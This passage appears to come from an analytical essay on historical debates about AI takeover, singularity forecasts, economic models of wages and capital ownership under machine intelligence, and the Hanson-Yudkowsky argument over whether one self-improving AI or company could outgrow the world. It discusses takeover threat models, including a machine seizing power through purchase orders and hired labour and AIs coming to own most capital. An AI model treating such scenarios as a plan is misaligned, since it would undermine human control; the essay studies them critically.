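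Clemmensen ended his message of 4 September by predicting that the superintelligence would come into existence within a decade. In *Re-introducing Dan Clemmensen*, Clemmensen (2001) told the list that he still expected the singularity no later than 2006. He added that he had told Damien Broderick to disregard any prediction made more than a year in advance. In January 2002 he called the date an arbitrary guess, though "not completely ridiculous". He thought the singularity might be a sudden phase change, like water freezing, that a small group could set off without warning once computers were good enough.

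The deadline passed without a superintelligence. On the phase-change view, an uneventful 2005 would have been no evidence against a singularity in 2006, so the deadline was the only part of the forecast that could be checked. The missed deadline counts in particular against Clemmensen's 1998 view that the hardware of the day might already be enough, with a mouse and a monitor for the human partner, and that only some of the software was missing. Many people spent the following years writing software on much faster machines, and no such partnership produced a runaway superintelligence.

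### What a scenario can prove

A month after the exchange, on 2 October 1996, Sandberg replied to a subscriber who had declared that nobody could stop the singularity. His reply, "House of Cards", described a scenario that he and others had played out as an exercise. A stock market crash, perhaps set off by an earthquake in Tokyo or by a small computer in Ulan Bator that "gets a stupid idea", brings down banks and then the insurance companies that have insured one another. People lose their savings, and governments spend what they have on rescuing banks and currencies. People band together for protection, and the state uses up still more of its resources by sending in the army to control them. The world ends up as a patchwork of farming communities and neo-feudal states in which nobody can do advanced research, so the singularity may still come, but much later.

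The subscriber who had called the singularity unstoppable asked how likely this was. Sandberg didn't know, but said that one participant in the exercise had called it the most realistic scenario, while an economist present had found it less likely than the others. He added that many of the list's grand visions took continued economic and technological growth for granted. Hanson was tempted to side with the economist, although he hadn't heard the other scenarios. He and Sandberg also disagreed about one part of the scenario. Sandberg thought deliberate delays in stock market systems could slow a crash, but Hanson thought they could easily make it much worse.

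On 9 October Sandberg explained that people who plan with scenarios don't normally estimate their probabilities. They use scenarios as learning tools or cautionary tales, and then look for signs that the world is moving towards one rather than another. His group had developed four scenarios that unfolded fairly smoothly, and had deliberately built this one around a single powerful event instead. (The set was probably the one Sandberg mentioned the following year, which a Swedish transhumanist group called Aleph had come up with over a weekend.) He doubted that anyone could work out the scenario's probability in practice, since people's assumptions are so often wrong.

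Clemmensen's story should be judged in the same way. A scenario can refute a claim that something is impossible if each step in the scenario is possible. The story's purchase orders and telephone calls are a good reply to the idea that a program without hands is harmless, because people already get things built that way. Someone might draw that idea from Forste's statement that a superintelligence can only compute. The story doesn't show that a machine could do it all in weeks, because that part depends on assemblers, which nobody has built.

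A scenario also cannot establish how likely its ending is. If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance of working once the earlier ones have, the whole plan has about a 33 per cent chance. With a 50 per cent chance at each step, it has about a 3 per cent chance. But this arithmetic can mislead sceptics, because a machine that fails at one method can try another. If it has two independent methods at each step, each with a 50 per cent chance of working, it has a 75 per cent chance of getting past each step and about a 24 per cent chance of completing all five. A low estimate for Clemmensen's particular plan therefore doesn't imply a low estimate for takeover in general.

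Looking for signs of Clemmensen's scenario is more useful than arguing over one number. Such signs include programs that improve their own code without a person's help, programs that hold money and place orders, and factories that can build most of their own parts. If none of these exist, the world is far from the ending he describes. Having all of them would remove most of the practical obstacles to that ending, but it wouldn't prove that a machine wanted to take over.

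In January 1999 Sandberg proposed a more careful method, in which list members would write down the possible technologies, work out roughly which depended on which, and discuss the consequences of each order of arrival. He warned that this could become extremely complex. Applying the method to Clemmensen's plan shows which assumptions can fail without stopping the takeover. The machine can earn money by working instead of by fraud. It can also build robots without assemblers, but it will then need human workers and suppliers for years, and they can refuse to serve it at any point during that time.

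## Economic models of wages, ownership and growth

Clemmensen's machine takes over by carrying out a plan. People could also lose their place in the economy without anyone planning it, because machines can do their jobs for less.

If a machine can do a person's job for $10,000 a year, no employer will pay a person more than that for the same work, so the machine's cost caps the wage. If that cost halves every two years, the cap falls to $5,000 after two years and about $312 after ten. The worker can avoid the cap by moving to a job that machines do badly. If no such job is left, she has to live on what she owns or what other people give her, even though she works as well as she ever did.

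Robin Hanson worked on this problem in several papers between 1994 and 2001, and raised a related concern in his 1996 warning to the list about machines that do a job for less money. His models assume only that people and machines look for a good deal, and don't require malice or theft.

### Workers who can copy themselves

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagined that AI proves so hard that people learn to upload brains before they can write an intelligent program. This could happen because copying a brain doesn't require understanding how it thinks.

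His example is a contract lawyer who has become an upload. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start without her savings, spouse or job and might owe money for its own hardware. The lawyer agrees if she expects the copy's wages, after loan payments, to support a life worth living. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until wages in contract law fall to the lowest income she would accept.

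Suppose 99 uploaded lawyers each insist on $50,000 a year and one will work for $5,000. If uploads couldn't copy themselves, she would take one job and barely affect the others. But she can copy herself, so her copies take nearly all the jobs, and the other 99 gain no protection from insisting on more. The number of lawyers goes up, even though most of the original lawyers are out of work.

Hanson thought several things would slow this down. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, so he expected janitors to be safe for longer than programmers. New workers need time to learn a job from their colleagues. A million copies of one person might be short of fresh ideas, and a family of copies might limit its own numbers to keep its wages up. But he thought investors would seek out capable people who would accept very little, because they would be the most likely to repay their loans. Those people's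 values would then spread. This prediction was an early form of the Darwinian argument that Bostrom later made in full.

Even so, Hanson thought nearly everyone could gain, because total wealth would rise as wages fell. Someone who owned a bit of everything, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads, would gain more from her investments than she lost in salary, even if she stopped working. He advised readers to prepare by buying mutual funds and real estate and looking for ways to trade part of their future wages for other assets.

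This advice is least useful to people without savings, who need it most. They can't buy a mutual fund, and an investor who expects wages to collapse won't pay much for a share of theirs. Hanson proposed that governments tax uploads and their copies instead of banning them, and give the money to whoever would otherwise lose. He conceded in a footnote that if each copy counts as a person, this tax takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich.

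Hanson also argued against delaying uploading, because if computers are already very cheap when it arrives, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads could fill almost every job before anyone else gets a chance. This is a reasonable worry about inequality among uploads, but a delay would give everyone else time to acquire shares and set up the financial institutions that Hanson's good outcome requires.

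### Two speeds of growth

Members of the list often assumed that a powerful enough technology would make the whole economy double in months. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, used supply and demand for capital to examine what this would take. He defined capital as anything that helps to make products, including skills.

Savers supply capital, and they want a return of r = p + a × g, where p is their impatience (about 3 per cent a year), a is their aversion to risk (about 1), and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person (about 2 per cent). These values give a return of 5 per cent. Growth raises the return because people who expect to be richer next year need a bigger reward for saving now.

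Technology determines the demand for savings. Hanson imagined ranking every possible investment project from best to worst. Savers fund the best projects first, and the worst project that still gets funded sets the market return.

He then added two accounting rules. Growth equals the fraction of capital used to make more capital, multiplied by the total return on it, and investors keep only part of that return because other people copy their ideas. If x is the fraction used to make more capital divided by the fraction of the return that investors keep, and population grows at 1.4 per cent a year, the equations reduce to r = 1.6/(1 − x) per cent. Hanson estimated x at 68 per cent for 1995, which again gives the 5 per cent return. At 90 per cent the return is 16 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 160 per cent.

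The economy therefore has a slow mode and a fast one. When x is well below 100 per cent, better technology mostly leads people to save more, and returns hardly change. When x is close to 100 per cent, saving can hardly rise further, so better technology raises returns and speeds up growth. By Hanson's estimates, x rose by 18 percentage points between 1905 and 1995. At that pace, the remaining 32 points would take 160 years, which fits his forecast that the economy might reach the fast mode in about a century and a half.

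In Hanson's model, a single invention could bring about very fast growth sooner only by raising the return on the worst project that anyone in the world still undertakes. Hanson doubted that this was easy, because most production needs many things at once. For example, making electricity free at the power station would make little immediate difference, since consumers mostly pay for its delivery. With ordinary risk aversion, the model also allows very fast growth only if investments on balance benefit people who didn't invest, so projects that enrich their owners by harming everyone else can't sustain it.

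He also argued that competition uses up unusual profits. Microsoft's hold on operating systems gave it very attractive investments, but many firms had earlier spent money trying to win that position. If investors foresaw that the leading AI project would own much of the economy, they would invest heavily in the race. The average investor might then earn no more than usual, but the winner would still own much of the economy.

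### From helping workers to replacing them

Four months later, Hanson described machine intelligence, a technology that might be broad enough. On 30 September 1998, he told the Extropians list that he had "finally" done a formal analysis of uploads and AI. He revised the paper, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 1998), until 2001.

Economists had known since David Ricardo in 1821 that machines might replace workers outright, but machines had mostly made workers more valuable. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wanted one model that could explain both. Horses show how this is possible. Carriages made horses more useful, and then cars replaced them. His simplest version uses a standard production equation:

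Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is total output, A the general level of technology, L labour, M ordinary computers and K all other capital. The exponents measure how much each input affects output, so one per cent more labour raises output by α per cent. Hanson adds the assumption that L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace people.

At first, intelligent machines cost too much to be worth buying, so U is zero. Competition then sets the wage at α × Y/H, so wages rise in proportion to output per person, and ordinary computers raise wages by raising output. Once intelligent machines are cheap enough to be worth buying, investors can choose between the two kinds of computer, and the wage must equal the yearly cost of using an intelligent machine.

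That cost is the machine's price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which the price is falling. A price that halves every two years falls at a continuous rate of about 35 per cent a year. At 5 per cent interest, a 25,000-dollar machine therefore costs about 10,000 dollars a year to use, which is the wage cap in the example above. When the price of machines halves, the wage halves too, and Hanson noted that wages might fall below what a person needs to live.

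Growth speeds up at the same time. Hanson chose α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, and let the population grow by 1.5 per cent a year and general technology by 1 per cent. Before machines replace labour, yearly growth is

(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3 per cent.

Afterwards computers take over labour's exponent as well as their own, so it becomes

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45 per cent.

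World output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The number of machine workers doubles about every ten months, so output per worker falls even as total output grows.

Under the June paper's rule for savers, if consumption per person grew by 43.5 per cent a year, savers would want a return of about 46 per cent instead of 5. That would roughly double the yearly cost of using a machine at any given price, but because machine prices halve every two years, it would delay the fall in wages by only about two years.

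These figures depend heavily on the inputs. Raising the exponents by a fifth cuts the doubling time to under six months. In another version, where technology improves with production experience, lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 the model no longer has a steady growth rate. Hanson preferred the first version because it was conservative. A model this sensitive can show that very fast growth is compatible with ordinary economics, but not when it would happen. Hanson also mentioned a separate, highly uncertain projection from historical growth, in which the economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. Growth had not come close to that rate by 2026.

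In the simplest version, machines also suddenly become able to do every job. Hanson therefore built another version in which jobs are ranked by how large an advantage people have over computers. Computers first take the jobs where that advantage is smallest, then move up the ranking. The human wage equals the cost of using a computer multiplied by the human advantage in the lowest-ranked job that people still do. If using a computer costs 10,000 dollars and a person is three times as productive as the computer in that job, she earns 30,000 dollars.

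In his numerical example, computers go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three quarters in four years. Output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, to about 2.25 times its starting level. But people are left with a third as many kinds of job, and their wage falls by a quarter. Wages can keep rising only if people's advantage over computers grows without limit as the jobs get harder, and the equations don't determine whether it does.

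Customers may also want human workers for the status of having them. If this keeps labour's exponent at 0.05 instead of letting it fall to zero, output doubles every 27 months. If the exponent dropped to 0.05 all at once, wages would fall to a fifth of their old level, but they would recover in about five and a half years and then keep rising with the economy. The long-run wage therefore depends on whether rich customers still spend a twentieth of their money on human company, care or performance, which cannot be predicted from trends in computer prices.

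Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, objected that Hanson modelled an economy with many more human-level workers and left out minds smarter than any human. The objection is fair, and it means the growth figures are limited evidence about superintelligence. But it gives no reason to expect higher wages, since a smarter machine would cap them at least as effectively.

### Who receives the machines' earnings

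Hanson's equations determine what machines earn, but not who gets the money. Investors will pay for a machine only if its earnings repay them, and he noted that this is true whether they own the machine or lend to one that owns itself. A self-owning machine could keep everything it earns after paying off its debt. Ownership would therefore make a large difference to human incomes, though not to human wages.

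Given the assumptions about technology, the equations imply that wages rise and later fall, growth speeds up, and the number of machines explodes. Hanson's more optimistic result, that human income could rise rapidly while wages collapse, requires people to keep a constant fraction of the world's capital. The equations don't guarantee that they will, or that this capital will be divided evenly among them.

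Two people might each earn 10,000 dollars at the job in the opening example, while one of them also gets 1,000 dollars a year from shares. After ten years, the wage cap is about 312 dollars for both. If the shareholder has saved as much of her income as other owners do, and so kept her fraction of world capital, Hanson's 45 per cent growth turns her 1,000 dollars into about 90,000. Her total income, initially a tenth higher than her colleague's, is then nearly 300 times as high.

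In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1994) expected robots to take over farming and manufacturing while people worked mainly to amuse one another. But entertainers can earn money only from someone who has it, and robots don't pay for entertainment, so money would accumulate with the owners of the robot industries. In what he called the "ridiculous extreme", warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could afford. Moravec proposed to deal with this problem through taxes.

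Moravec admitted that owners would still spend some of their profits, but he didn't think the majority would put up with "a minority of non-working hereditary capitalists". He expected them to vote to tax the robot companies and pay themselves pensions. The United States could start with Social Security by gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. He returned to the plan at greater length in his book *Robot* (1999).

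The companies would run without people. They would own property and sign contracts, as corporations do now, but could not vote. Their largest expense would be tax, so they would have to keep inventing things that human customers wanted. Moravec also wanted corporate law built into their software, including human rights, a duty to act together against outlaw companies, and antitrust rules that would require a company that grew too large to split itself up.

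The pensions look affordable. Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of output and vanish overnight, while output per person grows at the rate implied by Hanson's model. The tax needed to replace the lost wages would be highest in the first few years, falling to about 7 per cent of output after five years and less than 1 per cent after ten.

Collecting the tax is harder to guarantee. In Moravec's plan, companies need customers because they owe taxes, and customers have money because companies pay those taxes. If a company could make everything its owner wanted, it could stop paying the tax and would no longer need customers. Market demand therefore gives people no lasting control over the companies, and the plan depends on the vote and on the companies' built-in respect for law.

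Moravec saw little difficulty in keeping superior machines in bondage, because designers could make them enjoy it. Hanson had warned in March of the same year that treating uploads as property might be especially unwise, and he applied the warning to any AI able to want to revolt. The two were discussing different minds, since a designed machine need not share an upload's human dislike of servitude. Moravec's pensions depend on getting the design right, a problem Yudkowsky and Hibbard later disagreed about.

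### Capital in a fully automated world

Trammell and Patel (2025), an economist and a podcast host, revived the argument about ownership at the end of 2025 with their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. The essay builds on the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth keeps concentrating, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or another shock interrupts the process.

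Trammell and Patel think Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he argued that inequality tends to grow unless governments redistribute wealth. Capital needed workers to use it, and a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. When rich people accumulated capital, they therefore lowered its return and made workers more valuable, which limited inequality. Trammell and Patel argue that this limit would disappear if machines could produce goods without workers.

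Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily firms switch from workers to capital when workers become relatively more expensive. Accumulating capital raises the share of income that goes to its owners if the elasticity is above 1, and reduces it if the elasticity is below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital in the American economy was not highly substitutable for labour. They expect advanced AI to push the elasticity above 1.

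Suppose owners receive a third of all income and workers two thirds, and capital per worker then increases a hundredfold with no change in technology. Under the standard formula, the owners' share falls to less than 1 per cent if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one half, and rises to 83 per cent if it is 2. Wages still quadruple in the second case, because output grows sixteenfold and workers receive a sixth of it.

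A fall in labour's share of income is therefore different from a fall in wages. Trammell and Patel later added a note that wages might be very high even under full automation. In Hanson's model, wages fall because machines are perfect substitutes for people in every job and keep getting cheaper. Wages matter most for concerns about poverty, and labour's share matters most for concerns about who controls the economy.

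If nearly all income comes from capital, income will be distributed about as unequally as capital is. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For publicly traded shares they estimate well over 0.9, since the richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of them and the poorer half own 1 per cent. About 42 per cent of Americans own no shares. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

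These numbers are evidence against Hanson's hope that most people would be compensated through their investments. He had assumed that people would hold similar mixtures of assets, but the main asset of many poorer families is a cheap house, which Trammell and Patel point out would be of little use in a robot economy.

They expect inequality to keep widening after automation, because some people will save more and some will have access to better investments. Private firms, which small investors mostly can't buy into, held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import machines and employ underused workers to run them. Their incomes relative to those of rich countries would stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with.

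Like Moravec, Trammell and Patel want to tax the owners, but they raise a problem he didn't address, which is that capital can move between countries. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, she can send all new investment to the other. She would then have twice as much capital in the low-tax country after around a decade at a 5 per cent return, or in less than a year at 100 per cent. They conclude that a progressive tax on capital would have to be global, and they aren't confident that governments could agree on one.

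### How far the owners' share could rise

The economist Brian Albrecht replied in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (January 2026) that Trammell and Patel had jumped from a rising capital share of income to a share of 100 per cent. He accepted that it might reach 70 or 80 per cent. For it to reach 100 per cent, he argued, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must keep growing without limit. Unlimited growth requires the return on one more machine to stay above what investors demand, however many machines already exist, and a shortage of land or energy could end that growth.

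Albrecht added that fast progress makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want a 3 per cent return for waiting, a machine has to earn 33 per cent of its price every year.

That is a high bar in percentage terms, but Hanson's formula for the yearly cost of a machine already includes it. In his model, machines lose value even faster, at a continuous rate of 35 per cent a year, and the economy still booms because the percentage applies to an ever lower price. Obsolescence caused by cheaper replacements gives investors a reason to wait a little, but not to stop investing. That kind of obsolescence also ends if progress ends. Wear and tear and scarce resources are the more serious limits.

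Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, a follow-up to Trammell and Patel's essay, reports that labour's share of income falls toward zero in every canonical model of automation once automation is advanced enough. The reasoning is that if machines can do everything people do and outnumber them, they will collect more income, just as non-Italians together earn more than Italians. The models' agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they all assume that machines can do everything. Hanson's variant with human-only services drops this assumption, and labour's share settles at a low level instead of falling to zero.

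Whether capital's share of income ends at 80 or 100 per cent matters less for inequality than the dispute suggests, because with American shareholding as it is, an economy at 80 per cent would already be extremely unequal. The difference matters a great deal to workers, who at 80 per cent would still have wages to lose. Albrecht's objection to the tax applies in that case. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, a tax on capital leads them to save less until the return before tax has risen enough to make up for it. Workers then have fewer machines to work with and earn less. A global agreement doesn't prevent this, because people can avoid the tax by spending their money instead of investing it.

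Albrecht is right that such a tax can lower wages, but workers also gain income if the government distributes the revenue to them. A worker who loses $2,000 in pay and receives $5,000 from the tax is better off. The net effect on workers depends on how much the tax shrinks the economy, and it improves as wages become a smaller share of their income. Tom Holden, another critic, preferred to tax consumption, which burdens investment less. Trammell and Patel have since agreed that a flat consumption tax would be more efficient in their model, but it would not stop the ownership of capital from becoming more concentrated.

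Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks in *Dos Capital* that the economists are arguing about the wrong danger. He agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, but lists several they don't state: people have to remain the main owners of capital, make sensible decisions about it in a world of far more capable minds, and live under a government that can still collect taxes. If all this holds, he expects a very small tax to make everyone rich by present standards. He doesn't much mind if somebody else then owns a galaxy, though he is concerned that great wealth can buy political power.

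He doubts that all of this would hold. If AIs can own property, those that invest best will end up with most of it, and people's share will shrink towards nothing. If AIs can't own property, he thinks they will find it very hard to do business. Even that arrangement would work only if machines much more capable than people kept respecting property titles issued by human courts.

Hanson's advice to own shares works only while whoever runs a company keeps paying shareholders their part of its earnings. Courts and police provide some assurance that human managers will do so. If machines run the companies, and later the courts and police as well, a diversified portfolio protects its owner against falling wages but not against managers who stop paying.

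## Historical precedents for one project outgrowing the world

Hanson's equations describe an economy that speeds up as a whole. A single project can take over that economy only if it speeds up well before everyone else, or by much more than they do. No AI project had done so in the 1990s, so people looked for evidence in earlier bursts of growth and quickly disagreed about which ones counted.

### Which past events count

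On 17 September 1998, during the Extropians list's discussion of Vinge's paper, Hanson asked Yudkowsky which growth processes he would accept as analogies for "explosive growth", by which Hanson meant sudden and very rapid growth of the world economy. Hanson's list included the evolution of life, the growth of cities, the domestication of animals, human and animal learning, and progress in science, computer hardware and AI research. If Yudkowsky accepted none of them, Hanson asked what his theory was and what evidence could support it.

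Yudkowsky replied the same day, "None, of course." He had written a design for a self-improving AI and thought he could reason from it. He wrote that superintelligence would arrive because of facts about minds and fast manufacturing, and that comparing it to the printing press or to the first modern humans would make no difference. He applied the same standard to his own side, calling the popular argument from Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computer power, specious unless it came from a researcher who could explain how engineers would get there.

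The two had been arguing for nine days by then. On 8 September Hanson had drawn three lessons from human history. First, smarter people are better at making any given improvement, but people make the easy and valuable improvements first, which leaves harder ones for later. Second, the whole economy improves together, rather than anyone in it improving alone. Third, most growth comes from many small gains, because big, easy ones are rare. He saw no reason to expect an isolated AI to find a long run of big, easy gains in its own design.

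Yudkowsky objected that nature contains no intelligence that redesigns itself. Evolution shaped the human brain, and the brain shapes other things. When a program works on itself, he argued, each gain in intelligence either allows enough further gains to keep the process going or it doesn't. He therefore expected a self-improving AI to improve in bursts and get stuck between them. This is a fair reason to expect uneven progress, but it treats the AI as one process with one threshold. If a program has a hundred parts that speed up and get stuck at different times, its overall progress could look smooth.

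Yudkowsky then offered some history after all, writing that Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, had appeared very abruptly, and that AI research consisted of a few big successes among a great many failures. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, pointed out that these were analogies too. He added that if half a dozen insights had produced most of the progress in AI, someone could write them on one page, and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as the experts.

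Yudkowsky more or less wrote the page, summing up five landmarks of AI research in a sentence each. He added that the essential insight of general relativity also fits into two sentences, but that they take years to understand. In saying so, he conceded much of Hanson's point, because a project can't get far ahead on one insight alone if that insight is of little use without years of accumulated smaller ones.

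One of the five landmarks was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Doug Lenat that used its rules of thumb to improve those same rules. It was the closest thing to a real precedent that either Hanson or Yudkowsky had. Lenat concluded from it that researchers had already found most of the major advances and now had to collect huge numbers of small pieces of knowledge, which he tried to do in a project called Cyc. Hanson thought Lenat had learned the right lesson, but Yudkowsky disagreed because Cyc had failed at all its major goals. Judging by the language models of the 2020s, each man seems to have been half right. The models contain an enormous number of small pieces of knowledge, but they acquired them through a general learning method, whereas Cyc relied on people to enter them by hand.

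Hanson also distinguished between a jump in the growth rate and a jump in the level reached. The Cro-Magnons may have been able to multiply faster than their predecessors, but their numbers didn't rise a hundredfold in a few years. He thought history supported forecasts of faster growth, a much weaker claim than "AI gods in a few weeks".

Yudkowsky replied that evolution had improved brains and brains had improved culture, but brains had never improved brains. He concluded that a self-improving AI would follow a different equation, y′ = P(y), in which the speed of improvement depends on the AI's current level. Hanson had anticipated this argument, pointing out that cultures change what adults teach the young and are fully self-improving in that sense.

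The equation alone doesn't help much in predicting an AI's growth, because it allows almost any kind of growth. If P(y) is y, the AI doubles at regular intervals forever. If P(y) is the square root of y, each doubling takes longer than the last. If P(y) is y squared and the AI starts at 1, it reaches infinity after one unit of time. All three describe an AI that improves itself, so predicting its growth requires knowing P. Yudkowsky seems to have recognized this, since he said he would bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow his equation.

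Hanson found the closest thing to a timetable in an essay on Yudkowsky's website. There, computers as intelligent as people take over the design of computers and double their own speed in two years. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so computing power goes to infinity after four years. In a selection of the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson argued that if more thinking shortened the doubling time in proportion, the tripling of the world's population since 1930 should have shortened it, and it had not. As far as he knew, the growing number of hardware researchers had not shortened it either, though he asked whether anyone had figures.

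Damien Sullivan, another subscriber, noted that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. The loop in Yudkowsky's essay was therefore at least partly running, and it had produced steady doubling. Sullivan agreed that computers would take over more of the thinking, but saw no reason why growth should then become explosive.

Yudkowsky answered that the essay was an illustration and left out the main things he was counting on, such as nanotechnology and better rather than faster thinking. He forecast that with as much computing power as a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could build an AI with superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. The forecast is untested because he never got a project on that scale.

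Yudkowsky and Hanson also had no common measure of what they were forecasting. Yudkowsky said he didn't care about economic growth and expected a mind with a billion times the raw power of a human one. Hanson replied that computers already beat people by that much at arithmetic. He proposed measuring intelligence by the income it can earn, because that reflects an ability to solve real problems, and asked Yudkowsky to suggest another measure if he disliked this one. Income is a good measure for questions about control of the economy, but it would miss a machine that was working on itself in secret and selling nothing, which is the case people worried about most.

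Hanson also asked why, if so many experts agreed with Yudkowsky, none had published an editorially reviewed analysis. Peter McCluskey, another subscriber, doubted that more than half a dozen people met Yudkowsky's standard for an expert, and suspected they had never encountered informed disagreement.

Yudkowsky had written on 11 September that "battling analogies" could not settle anything, and that people should argue about the workings of a specific AI. He was right about analogies, since two people can keep citing precedents indefinitely. But arguing about an AI that exists only as a design can't settle the matter either, because people disagree about whether the design would work.

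### Smaller rewards for going first

By 2008 Hanson had developed his history further. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a blog post from that June, he recommended forecasting from the record of similar cases instead of imagining how the present case might unfold, since people who reason about details forget how quickly their errors add up. He cited four times when growth switched to a much faster mode: the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago.

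Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, written the same year for IEEE Spectrum, adds that the switch to farming took a few millennia and the switch to industry a few centuries, in each case much less time than the previous economy had needed to double. If the pattern holds, the next switch will take a few years at most, and Hanson expected the economy to double every week to every month afterwards.

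So the sceptic in this debate accepted extremely fast growth. He doubted that one party would have it to itself, because early adopters seemed to have gained less from each switch than from the one before. He suggested three reasons:

1. Fewer generations now fit into each doubling of the economy, so a family or firm with a head start has less time to multiply before others catch up.
2. Creatures that can't share information spread a new insight only by displacing those without it. People can copy it.
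3. Competitors who depend on one another find it harder to displace one another. Britain started the industrial revolution but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe.

The first reason may reverse. When an economy doubles every fifteen years, each doubling spans about half a human generation. If software can copy itself in an hour and the economy doubles every month, each doubling spans about 700 software generations. Hanson acknowledged that this reason was sensitive to such changes and relied more on the other two.

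A reader objected to the second, arguing that competitors can usually copy a farming method or a machine by inspecting it, but an AI company can keep its code on its own servers. This makes copying harder, but rivals can still hire the company's staff and study how its product behaves.

The third reason is reassuring about one company pulling ahead, but much less so about one group of countries. Hanson noted that Western Europe gained more on outsiders than Britain gained on Western Europe. Much of Africa and Asia came under European rule during that period, and the small gap between Britain, France and Belgium did little to help the people living there.

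The trend also rests on only three comparisons between four switches, and the first two switches happened among animals that could hardly pass on what they knew. The record shows that a lead in a new mode of growth can spread quickly, but not how quickly the next such lead would spread.

### A company that keeps its tools to itself

Hanson and Yudkowsky held their longest debate that autumn, on the blog Overcoming Bias. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

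Hanson began on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that can be used to improve one another. It plans to spend millions on improving the set, sell at most a few minor patents, and use everything else to make its own toolmakers more productive. Once its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries, it plans to end its secrecy and "basically 'take over the world.'" Hanson asked his readers what would convince them, as investors, that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

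Yudkowsky answered that UberTool's invention would have to be as important as the human brain. He added that he would be suspicious if the company talked about return on investment, because people who really expected to take over the world wouldn't talk like that.

Hanson then offered the American engineer Douglas Engelbart's project as a real candidate. In 1962 Engelbart had proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and he led a skilled team that did this for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. He had understood how powerful computers could be earlier than almost anyone. But the team's tools hadn't made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team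 broke up.

Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because a useful tool needs a few key insights and also thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He could think of small teams that had suddenly gained great power, but none that had done it by using tools to improve tools. He asked why, if that made UberTool a bad bet, a small team of AIs was a better one.

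Engelbart's example is good evidence that having the right idea early isn't enough. It is weaker evidence about machines that do the thinking themselves, because people using Engelbart's tools still did the thinking, at the usual speed. One failure also rules out little. If one team in ten with Engelbart's advantages would take over the world, we should still expect a failure like his nine times out of ten.

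Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart differed from the two earlier occasions on which, in his view, something had taken over the world. He said he didn't mean farming or industry, and one of the two was evidently the human brain. He had rejected all analogies in 1998, but was now using a precedent of his own. Hanson partly accepted a similar one, noting that the present form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth.

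On 16 November Hanson listed factors that determine how far the winner of a competition gets ahead. Leads grow when early wins make later wins easier, when success depends on a few crucial choices, and when the first to grab a resource can easily defend it. They shrink when information leaks, when competitors share standards, need one another's products or own shares in one another, and when each can survive in its own niche. Antitrust law can also limit them. Hanson thought the first life took over far more completely than farming or industry did mainly because information had since become leakier.

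Yudkowsky agreed with every item but added what he called "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He focused mostly on this factor and cumulative advantage, which he thought explained why human brains took over and Engelbart didn't. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and that he didn't see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. By this stage they agreed on nearly the whole list but disagreed about the size of one or two items, for which neither had a measurement.

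### Supply chains and short leads

Yudkowsky made his most concrete case in *Total Nano Domination*, which deals with nanotechnology because he thought it simpler than AI. He began with a concession. People had used computers to improve computers for decades, yet no person, group or country had compounded its lead and taken over the world. (Readers brought up Colossus, the codebreaking computer that helped Britain in the Second World War. That was a real military advantage, but Britain didn't turn it into a growing share of the world's computing.)

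His explanation was the supply chain. Engelbart could improve his software, but he bought his chips and electricity from other companies, which his improvements did not help. A company that keeps its tools secret gets a compound return only on the things it makes itself. Molecular factories that built their own parts and solar cells from raw materials would bring most of the supply chain inside one organization, whose owner could then grow without relying on the outside economy.

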